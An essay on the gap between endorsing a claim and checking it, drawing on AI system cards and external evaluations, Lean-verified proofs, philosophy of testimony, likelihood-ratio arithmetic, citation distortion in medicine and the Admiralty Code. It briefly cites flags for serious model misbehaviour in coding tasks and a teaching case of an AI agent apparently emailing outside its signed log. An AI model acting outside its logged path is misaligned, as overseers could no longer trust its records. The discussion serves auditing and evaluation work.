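# Who Vouches for a Claim and Whether Anyone Checked It

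## Who stands behind a claim and what was checked

Most of what people believe about medicines, aircraft, company accounts and computer systems comes from somebody else. Anyone who receives such a claim can ask who is making it and what anyone did that could have shown it to be false. The first answer doesn't settle the second, because a respected organisation can publish a claim that nobody has tested, and a stranger can publish one that any reader can test in an afternoon. The distinction is pressing for artificial intelligence because much of what the public knows about the safety of AI systems comes from documents written by their developers.

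A system card is a document in which a developer describes what an AI system can do, what risks it poses and how the developer tested it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic writes, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." By Anthropic's definition, a model crosses that threshold if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

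Anthropic makes the claim about its own product, and it ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. Its tests with experts could have shown the claim false. In one, experts, some from outside Anthropic, worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. In a separate 16-hour exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts used the model to plan a crop's defence against an engineered fungus. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure.

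Vouching for a claim, or endorsing it, means putting one's name or reputation behind it, whether or not one has tested it. Checking a claim means doing something that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. Anthropic did both. The expert ratings count as a check because the scale included a score for a model as good as a world leader, and no expert gave it. But three chemists who disagree by most of the scale would be poor at detecting a model slightly over the threshold. Another judge might also have reached a different verdict because of the generalists' success, although the specialists they matched were not the handful of world leaders whom the threshold concerns.

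In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the successor model and agreed that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to make clear what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, readers can't tell how much worse the test results would have had to be.

Every check also covers only a particular claim, version, set of conditions and date. Participants in the human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 generally worked with an earlier snapshot from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative. The automated CB-2 tests ran on the final version. The card explains this two pages after its summary of findings, which says that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final snapshot, so someone who reads only the summary will be mistaken about which version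 the human-run tests generally used.

### Four combinations

Conflation here means treating a source's reputation as if it showed that someone had checked the claim. This can do harm because reputable sources sometimes don't check their claims and unknown sources sometimes do.

Mathematics offers clear cases of checking because a small program can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean versions. OpenAI vouched for the results, and anyone can rerun the check. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. The missing number matters for judging how often the model succeeds, which the Lean files don't cover, but it doesn't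 affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

Proofs from people with no reputation in the field can pass the same test. *Updates*, by the pseudonymous programmer gasstationmanager (2026), describes a registry that re-verifies Lean projects by outside authors, many of them new to the language. A file that compiles may still prove something other than the theorem its author claims to prove. For an earlier project, gasstationmanager therefore kept the theorem statements in a separate directory and used two tools to compare each proof with its statement, so that a reader need not know or trust the proof's author.

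Reputable sources make many statements without reporting any test. In the passage on training data, Anthropic writes that its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. Anthropic is in a position to know, and the statement may well be true, but the passage gives an outsider nothing to check. An unknown operator who writes "our agent is safe" gives readers even less to go on. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses those words as an example of a claim that fails before anyone examines a record, because it names no policy, no period and no evidence that would settle it.

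| | Checked | No reported check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputable source** | OpenAI's ten results, with proofs that anyone can rerun in Lean | Anthropic's statement that it does not access password-protected pages |
| **Unknown source** | A newcomer's proof, compared with a separate statement of the theorem by tools such as those gasstationmanager uses | An unknown operator's "our agent is safe" |

Both headings simplify, since reputations and checks come in degrees. An empty record of checking does not make a claim false, either.

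### Speakers and ways of getting evidence

People often label statements about a product self-declared, third-party or observed. These labels mix two scales, though they look like a single ranking from weak to strong. "Self-declared" and "third-party" identify who made the statement, while "observed" means that the evidence came from somebody recording how the product behaved. A statement can therefore carry two of the labels at once, and a "third-party" label doesn't show whether the third party checked anything.

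ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the terms that inspectors and certifiers use when they establish whether a product, service, person or claim meets stated requirements. It classifies assessment activities by who performs them. A first-party activity is carried out by the provider of the object, or by the person or organisation under assessment. It remains first-party if a consultant does the work on the provider's behalf and under its control. A second-party activity is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser. This category also includes consumer groups and regulators who protect consumers, whom many people would call third parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

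In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. An assessor could be free of the provider's control and still hope for a particular result.

All three kinds of speaker appear in AI developers' publications, but their evidence does not match the ladder. OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which its model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models. That evidence is first-party and observed. On its launch page for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published comments from early customers who had run their own tests. Those customers are second parties, but Anthropic controlled the page where their findings appeared.

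Outsiders sometimes repeat a claim without checking it. When Anthropic compares its models with those of competitors, it generally takes the competitors' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, though in some cases it ran the tests itself. Most of these figures are therefore not new measurements, even though Anthropic is independent of its competitors as the standard defines it (and hardly impartial).

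A single assessment can also combine a third party's conclusion with evidence that is partly observed and partly taken on the developer's word. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It based this mainly on the model's performance in a programming task and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and a researcher interview.

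ISO/IEC and software engineers use "attestation" differently. ISO/IEC defines it as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet the requirements. The decision follows a review of earlier work such as sampling, testing or inspection. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party one is called a certification, or an accreditation if its subject is itself an assessment body. Second-party attestation has no name of its own. The standard also defines the scope of attestation as the range or characteristics of the objects that the statement covers. Under these definitions, nobody can properly attest without an earlier assessment. Software engineers use the word more loosely for any formal statement, often digitally signed, that something is true, so a person with a signing key can produce one without testing anything.

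### Three kinds of AI document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It is written for the people who must decide whether the system may operate, who are regulators in some industries and often the developer's own management. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims.

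A model card, or system card when it covers a whole system, is a developer's published account of a model's uses, tests and limits. Anthropic publishes one with each release, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Customers choosing a model, researchers, journalists and officials read these cards, but most of them presumably read only the summary.

Agent attestations concern AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or making purchases. An attestation may identify the agent's operator, list the agent's permissions, or record what it did. The agent card is a related machine-readable file in which the operator declares what the agent is and what it can do. Many readers are other programs, which have to decide in a fraction of a second whether to deal with the agent. Auditors may read the records after something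 has gone wrong.

The three documents serve different purposes, and each can present declarations, outside assessments and observations side by side in the same typeface.

### Four forms of the confusion

The most obvious mistake is to treat a source's reputation as if it were a test. Anthropic wrote that it considers Claude Sonnet 5's help to would-be makers of chemical and biological weapons "to be limited", and noted some uncertainty. This is a judgement, and Anthropic presents it as one. Anyone who repeats it as "tests show that Sonnet 5 gives little help" is reporting the developer's opinion as a test result. Relying on a good source is often sensible, since nobody can repeat every test, but a source's endorsement should raise a reader's confidence less if the source would have readily endorsed a false claim too.

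Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". More than forty people from universities, institutes and evaluation firms signed the paper, but a note on its first page says that authorship does not entail endorsement of every claim. A reader who assumes that all of them endorse a given sentence will probably overestimate its support.

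In software, a signature can take the place of reputation. A valid digital signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. In a teaching case by Zhao, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders and keeps a signed log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Verifying the signature again will not show which of these happened, because the signature covers only the entries someone supplied.

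Other readers overstate what a real check covered. An independent evaluator, METR, did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR's summary concerns the model's ability to do AI research and development, and its conclusions don't cover weapons. It reports METR's observations as of 23 September about a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls an early one. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat the assessment of one part as if it settled the risk of the whole system or company. They add that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

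Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but rerunning it doesn't show whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. A person still has to read the statement to check that. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on the OpenAI release, this means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

Readers can mistake repetition for confirmation when they find the same claim in several places. For example, METR's summary appears both on its website and in Anthropic's system card. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Both copies describe the same evaluation. Similarly, when a competitor copies a developer's benchmark score into a comparison, the score has still been measured only once.

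Mowshowitz's agreement with Anthropic about CB-2 is partly independent. Mowshowitz examined Anthropic's reasoning, and in the same review rejected Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for the automation of research. But the agreement relies on the results that Anthropic reported, so if the experts' ratings were wrong, both verdicts could be wrong.

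## What an endorsement is worth in theory

A reader who can't rerun a developer's tests has to decide how far to believe the developer, or an outsider who agrees with the developer. Philosophers study this problem as part of their work on testimony, which is anything people learn from what others say or write. They have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a speaker has to earn a listener's trust or starts out with it. Probability theory doesn't settle that dispute, but a reader who has some idea of how often an endorser checks can use it to work out how much the endorsement is worth.

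### Earned trust and default trust

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts, so trust should vary with experience. He thought listeners were right to be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or hesitate or insist too loudly. A witness can also do less to establish an unusual event than an ordinary one. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, but the reports were true, so a sensible rule for weighing testimony can still give the wrong answer.

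Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Critics doubt that anyone has the evidence it requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out their objections. To establish that people in general tell the truth about history or medicine, a listener would have to confirm a great many facts in person or rely on more testimony. Some reductionists ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on that occasion. But most people think a three-year-old is justified in believing its parents, and a traveller in believing a stranger's directions to a hotel, though neither has much evidence about the speaker.

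Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic of Hume, argued that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, much as people believe their eyes. He reasoned that nature or God has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when they shouldn't believe it. The usual objection is that this view permits gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger, but that hardly seems enough to make belief reasonable. Some philosophers compromise by saying that children may trust by default but adults need evidence before they believe.

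The choice between Hume and Reid matters less in practice than one might expect, because both allow evidence about the speaker to change whether a listener should believe a claim. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may well be entitled to believe the voice, but then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be sincere but has not looked at the cars, so the listener loses any entitlement to believe the description.

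### Why deferring is usually rational

Nobody has time to check more than a small fraction of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some personal beliefs held without evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needed a rebuilt carburettor. Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, also doubted that any amount of effort would be enough to assess the evidence for relativity.

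Experts are in much the same position. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on short-lived charmed particles, reported in an article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events, and one group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. A physicist working alone would have finished long after other teams had found better methods. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

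Hardwig concludes that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything will have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. The layperson may therefore have to accept that the objection fails even though it still looks convincing. Patients who read up on their symptoms and diagnose themselves still face this problem. Finding the best expert is difficult, but even a mediocre expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own.

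This is a strong argument, and it applies to most of what anyone knows about AI systems as much as to physics. But Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably decline to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can examine the argument itself and will find out if it is bad.

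Hardwig's argument for deference also requires that someone has carried out the necessary inquiry. One person may rely on a second who relies on a third, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The layperson needs good reason to think that the expert has done the inquiry, and credentials show only that the expert could have done it. The argument is therefore strongest when the expert has investigated the question at hand or is passing on the findings of someone who has.

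### Choosing between experts

When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, Hardwig advises suspending judgement or, if that is impossible, admitting that the choice has no rational basis. Goldman is a little more hopeful, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' assessments of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

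Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because a coached witness can have both.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and that novices can use them because some questions become easy to answer with time. Otherwise, someone who can't answer questions in a field presumably couldn't mark an expert's past answers either. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that the machine works again after a repair. Having verified a few experts this way, a novice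 can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

A juror cannot gather such a record during a trial. Track records also help least with claims about rare disasters, because a source can be wrong about those for years before anyone finds out.

### The arithmetic of an endorsement

Goldman measures the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

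Suppose a respected endorser receives a claim and checks it with probability *q*. If the claim passes the check, the endorser backs it, and if it fails, the endorser stays silent. If the endorser doesn't check the claim, they back it anyway. Suppose also that the check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. These figures are invented and describe a fairly good test.

A true claim can win the endorsement by passing a check, which has probability 0.9*q*, or by escaping one, which has probability 1 − *q*. For a false claim the corresponding probabilities are 0.05*q* and 1 − *q*. The likelihood ratio of the endorsement is therefore

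[0.9*q* + (1 − *q*)] / [0.05*q* + (1 − *q*)].

| Share of claims checked (*q*) | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after endorsement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 81% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 24% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |

An endorsement from someone who checks four claims in five and endorses the rest unchecked is worth far less than one from someone who checks everything. Out of 1,000 false claims, this endorser checks 800 and endorses 40 of them by mistake, then endorses the other 200 unchecked. Most of the false claims endorsed were never checked, so a better test would hardly help. Even if it caught every false claim it was applied to, the ratio of the endorsement rate for true claims to the rate for false ones would rise only from 3.8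 to 4.6.

Telling readers which claims were checked would help much more. A reader who knows that a claim passed the check can use the full ratio of 18, and one who knows that nobody checked it can ignore the endorsement. Without that information, readers have to apply the same ratio of 3.8 to every claim from this source, which is too low for the checked claims and too high for the rest.

A refusal to endorse can also be informative. In this model the endorser refuses only after a failed check, so a refusal lowers confidence in the claim from 50% to about 10%, no matter how rarely the endorser checks. But readers seldom learn of refusals, and a missing endorsement may only mean that nobody asked for one.

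A claim's initial probability matters as much as Hume supposed. If a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, an endorsement from someone who checks everything raises that to about 15%.

The same arithmetic partly supports Hardwig. Suppose a layperson's own check passes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 1.5. An endorser who used the better test on only two claims in five would be a slightly better guide. Deferring to a somewhat careless expert can therefore beat doing one's own research, although neither would justify much confidence.

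### Second endorsements

Goldman shows that a second endorsement sometimes adds nothing to the first. He begins with a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru accepts a claim, every disciple will accept it too, whether it is true or false. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion therefore learns nothing about the claim by polling the disciples, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

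This holds even if the disciples are not slavish. Suppose that a second endorser repeats 80% of the first one's endorsements, chosen without regard to their truth. Once the first has endorsed a claim, the probability that the second agrees is 0.8 whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second endorsement adds support only if the second endorser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

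An opinion can have this property without being entirely separate from the first. Two eyewitnesses, or two laboratories running their own experiments, form their views separately. But a reviewer who reads the first endorser's reasoning and looks for flaws also adds evidence, provided the reviewer would have objected to a bad argument. If two endorsers run separate checks on every claim, and their errors are unrelated, their ratios multiply to 18 × 18 = 324, which raises a 50% probability to 99.7%.

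In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. If a listener doesn't know whether a guru is any good, and the disciples are good at picking gurus, their loyalty is some evidence in the guru's favour. But it is evidence about the guru in general, so a listener who already knows the guru's record gains little from it.

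Listeners also have to decide what to assume when they don't know whether experts are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners may presume independence until they have a reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third person. Counting the experts on each side can therefore mislead, and a small group of reliable experts who work separately may deserve more weight than a larger group who follow the same leaders.

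### Agreement between weak sources

Even poor sources can be valuable together if they are independent. Sixteen endorsers who each checked only a fifth of the claims they saw would together provide slightly more evidence than one who checked everything, if each separately chose what to check and their mistakes were unrelated.

Agreement can be far stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how intelligence services should weigh informants, uses the example of an informant who can't remember a seven-digit code and guesses. On its own, the guess is almost worthless. Then a second informant, who has had no contact with the first, gives the same seven digits. The chance that two random guesses would match is one in ten million.

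The paper concludes that the informants' reliability hardly matters in such a case, as long as it is greater than zero. If it were zero, a match would be a coincidence and the number would be no likelier to be right. If each informant has a 1% chance of really remembering the code and otherwise guesses at random, a match makes the number about 99.9% likely to be correct. With a yes-or-no question, agreement between the same informants would raise the probability from 50% to only 51%, because people who are guessing agree half the time. Agreement between independent sources is more surprising when the answer was less likely beforehand, an effect Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had analysed in 2003.

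The result is fragile because it depends on the informants being independent. Both might have named a familiar number, such as a taxi company's. If there were even one chance in a thousand of that, the code they agreed on would be only about 9% likely to be right.

Bovens and Hartmann also considered inferring how reliable sources are from how well they agree. *From Unreliable Sources* sides with the philosopher Erik Olsson, who rejected this because one source's reliability doesn't depend on another's. The objection seems too strong, since agreement can be evidence of reliability without causing it. The matching codes, for example, are a good reason to think that both informants remembered. The paper's practical warning is better founded. An adversary can produce any number of sources that tell the same false story, and analysts who grade sources by agreement will rate them highly.

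Repetition can also lose information. In the paper, reliability is the share of the original information that survives transmission. If a report retains 50% of that information and the next source preserves 90% of what is left, 45% remains (0.9 × 0.5). On this measure, a faithful messenger can at best keep a report's reliability the same.

### A medical claim that spread by citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured how this kind of dependence affected a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in PubMed that discussed whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in those fibres. The 242 papers cited one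 another 675 times on this point. Greenberg classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and used network analysis to find the papers with the most authority.

Only a few papers contained data that could have shown the claim to be false. Four influential ones supported it, all from the same laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave counts of affected fibres, and their reagents did not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor, so one technical error could have affected all four.

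Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in all. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers, which also found the precursor in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

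Later authors cited the ten papers 214 times for their data. The four supportive papers received 94% of those citations and the six critical ones 6%. Nobody published a refutation of the critical results. Researchers, including those at the laboratory that had produced some of these results, mostly didn't mention them.

The claim spread mostly through papers with no new data. Greenberg traced 220,553 chains of supportive citations through the network, and 95% of them passed through four review articles by one research group. The chains overlap heavily, so their number exaggerates the amount of support, but the 95% figure shows that most of it ran through a few papers. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, compared with 21 critical ones.

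Some papers also stated a claim with more certainty than the source they cited for it. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given for this claim about timing, nine led to papers that contained nothing on the subject. Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found selective citation or invented support in eight.

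Greenberg did not test whether β amyloid damages muscle, so the claim may still be true. The study also covers only one claim, which Greenberg picked for its importance to patients, so it can't show how often this happens. Interpreting each citation also takes judgement. A second investigator validated the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. But the central finding doesn't depend on fine judgements. The papers overwhelmingly supported the claim, even though more independent laboratories had critical data than supportive data.

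Greenberg's explanation doesn't require dishonesty. Many authors may never have heard of the critical results, because no review article mentioned them. Joining the consensus also made it easier to publish and win grants. Even a careful reader can't see some kinds of dependence. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn of a study through an intermediary and then cite only the original, which makes a borrowed opinion look like a separate reading.

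### What the formula leaves out

The share of claims that an endorser checks depends on how much effort checking takes and what happens to people who endorse falsehoods, but the formula treats it as fixed. Hume gave the shame of being caught in a falsehood as one reason testimony is worth anything, and wanted witnesses with a reputation to lose. But he also wanted the events to have happened so publicly that any falsehood would be exposed.

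That second condition is easy to forget. Suppose a check costs $10,000 and catches 95% of false claims, one claim in ten is false, and being exposed for endorsing a false claim would cost the endorser $1 million. If money were the only consideration, checking would pay only if a false claim had at least about a one-in-ten chance of exposure. A famous endorser with much to lose may therefore still not check claims that outsiders can't test. Auditors whose clients pay them face further pressures.

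Endorsers with an interest in the answer may also test a claim until it passes. If a test passes 5% of false claims, a false claim has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. If the endorser reports only the pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.5, even though the report of that one test is accurate.

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have slanted their studies, withheld the disappointing ones, or sponsored research only on their better drugs. The figures don't show which. But a reader who expects 95% of company studies to avoid an unfavourable conclusion can't learn much when one does. If the reader starts out 50% confident in a drug,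 such a result can't justify more than about 53% confidence. For a non-profit study, the limit is 81%.

Sources also choose which claims to endorse, which can make a track record misleading. If 95% of the claims that reach an endorser are true, the endorser can pass on every one without checking and be right 95% of the time, yet the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how an adversary could exploit this by feeding analysts many true but unimportant reports before one harmful lie. The source's past accuracy would be very weak evidence about the last report, because the adversary had no reason to lie in the earlier ones.

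## Experiments on how people and language models weigh sources

To use a likelihood ratio, a reader has to judge how strongly a source's statement supports a claim separately from how plausible the claim was before the source made it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether military intelligence officers can do this, because armies use a rating system that requires it. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, which now read and summarise conflicting documents for many people.

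### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. Whoever passes on a report rates the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. In the 1970s, the US Army called the second scale "accuracy" and used the following wording.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
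|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Raters base the letter on the source's record. They base the number on how well the report fits what analysts already know and whether other sources confirm it. They are instructed to judge the two independently. An A5 report therefore contradicts the rest of the evidence but comes from a source who has always been dependable. An E1 report comes from a source with a poor record, but other sources have confirmed it.

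Neither scale records what anyone did to test the report. A rating of 1 comes closest because it requires confirmation from another source, while ratings of 2 to 5 express only degrees of plausibility. Even a 1 can mislead, though, and Samet (1975) asks in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* what a rater should do when a few sources confirm one another about something highly improbable. The answer depends on whether they all heard it from the same person.

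### Matched pairs

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) counted the ratings on reports from a US Army field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a letter and a number at the same level, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were rated B2.

Raters may simply have chosen a letter and then picked the number to match. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 also suits raters because it makes a report look valuable without sounding overconfident. But careful raters would also produce some matching, since a usually reliable source will usually send reports that are probably true. We can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the matching was laziness.

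A follow-up study by Baker and Mace suggests that raters found the credibility number harder to assign than the reliability rating. Officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answers about half the time on credibility and much less often on reliability. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

Samet then tested how US Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course read the codes. Of the 49 who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 for incoherent answers, so the results describe only the 37 who answered coherently. In one task, the officers saw a letter and estimated how likely each number was to accompany it, then did the same in reverse. Ten treated the scales as independent and gave every number the same chance whatever the letter was. The other 27 expected the levels on the two scales to match.

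The ten were following the field manual, but the 27 would have made better predictions, because in the field exercise a B nearly always came with a 2.

Other tasks measured how much each scale affected the officers' judgement of whether a report was true. Samet told them that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and that a report naming the first camp had a rating of, say, A3, while a report naming the second had a C1. Over 100 such choices, the officers sided with the report with the better credibility rating 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later. They also estimated the probability that a report with each combination of ratings was true. The averages for the four extreme combinations were:

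| | Completely reliable source (A) | Unreliable source (E) |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed by other sources (1)** | 96% | 75% |
| **Improbable (5)** | 38% | 14% |

On average, lowering reliability by two levels had about the same effect as lowering credibility by one. Nearly all the officers said that if they could have only one rating, they would choose the credibility of the information.

The officers agreed closely on how to rank the combinations but not on what the words meant. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, and others took it to mean 80%. Their interpretations of "possibly true" covered the same range.

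The officers did not let a source's standing outweigh evidence about the report, but in the choices between camps Samet had told them to assume that the ratings were correct. In the field, the rater may have derived the number from the letter. An analyst who ignores the B and follows the 2 could therefore still be relying on the source's reputation without knowing it.

### What people mean by "trustworthy"

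In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave the codes to 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and the United Kingdom, and then to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the codes without any reports. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

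The analysts rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information but thought the E1 information was more likely to be accurate. The trustworthiness question asked about the information and didn't mention the source, so they were not confusing the questions by accident. The trustworthiness result appeared in all three pairs of codes that set a better source against better information. The accuracy result was weaker, with a small difference that appeared only in the most extreme pair. Members of the public also gave higher trustworthiness ratings to the better source in two of the three pairs, but showed no clear difference on accuracy.

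When people call information trustworthy, they may be describing where it came from. Readers who doubt what a document says could still rate it as trustworthy in a survey. Researchers who want to know whether readers believe a claim should ask them how likely it is to be true.

The choice of word may matter less when people decide whether to act on information. The analysts' accuracy ratings predicted how likely they said they were to use the information, but their trustworthiness ratings did not. Members of the public were less consistent. When both the source and the information had poor ratings, their trustworthiness ratings also predicted their willingness to use the information.

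The two studies differ in how far credibility outweighed reliability. Samet's officers rated E1 far above A5, at 75% against 38%, while Kelly and colleagues found a slight difference among analysts and none among the public. Kelly and colleagues think this may be because Samet attached the codes to a plausible report about an attack, while their own participants saw only the codes. If that is right, people attend more to the evidence for a claim when they can see the claim.

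The 2025 study also undermined earlier evidence that conflicting codes confuse people. Mandel and colleagues (2023) had asked analysts the same questions twice and found that their answers changed less when the letter and number matched, as in A1, than when they conflicted, as in A5. But matched codes such as A1 and E5 attract ratings near the ends of the scale, and the scoring rule tended to give extreme ratings lower errors.

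Kelly and colleagues used a different rule and found that answers were steadiest for intermediate codes, such as A3. They found the same pattern when they rescored the 2023 data from 57 analysts. Their rule mildly penalises extreme ratings, so it may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The fairest test compares codes that attract similar ratings. In the 2023 data, responses to C3 were steadier than responses to E1, but not reliably steadier than responses to A5. Conflicting ratings may still confuse people, but these experiments don't establish that they do.

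### One rating or two

The instruction to judge the scales independently could mean two things. It may mean that a rater shouldn't let their judgment of either the source or the report sway their judgment of the other. People could in principle do that, though 24 of Samet's 37 officers said they couldn't. Or it may mean that the letter gives no information about the number. That can't be right as long as reliable sources send more true reports than unreliable ones, which is presumably what makes them reliable.

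Samet argues that the scales should not be independent. If a rater knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's past record. Samet describes the number as the probability that a report is true given all other available information, and that information includes the source's record unless someone deliberately leaves it out.

Samet therefore proposed replacing both ratings with one probability that the report is true. The rater would consider the source's reliability, reports that confirm or contradict this one, and the wider situation. Of the 37 officers, 21 liked the idea of a single scale. Irwin and Mandel also favour numerical probabilities. They argue that the existing methods hide the rater's subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and they would replace the fixed scales with guidelines that vary with the context.

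Probabilities have a large advantage over phrases because people can score them. About 70% of the reports that a rater puts at 70% should turn out to be true. If only 40% do, the rater is overconfident and can learn to do better. Nobody can score "fairly reliable" this way when one officer takes it to mean 40% and another 80%.

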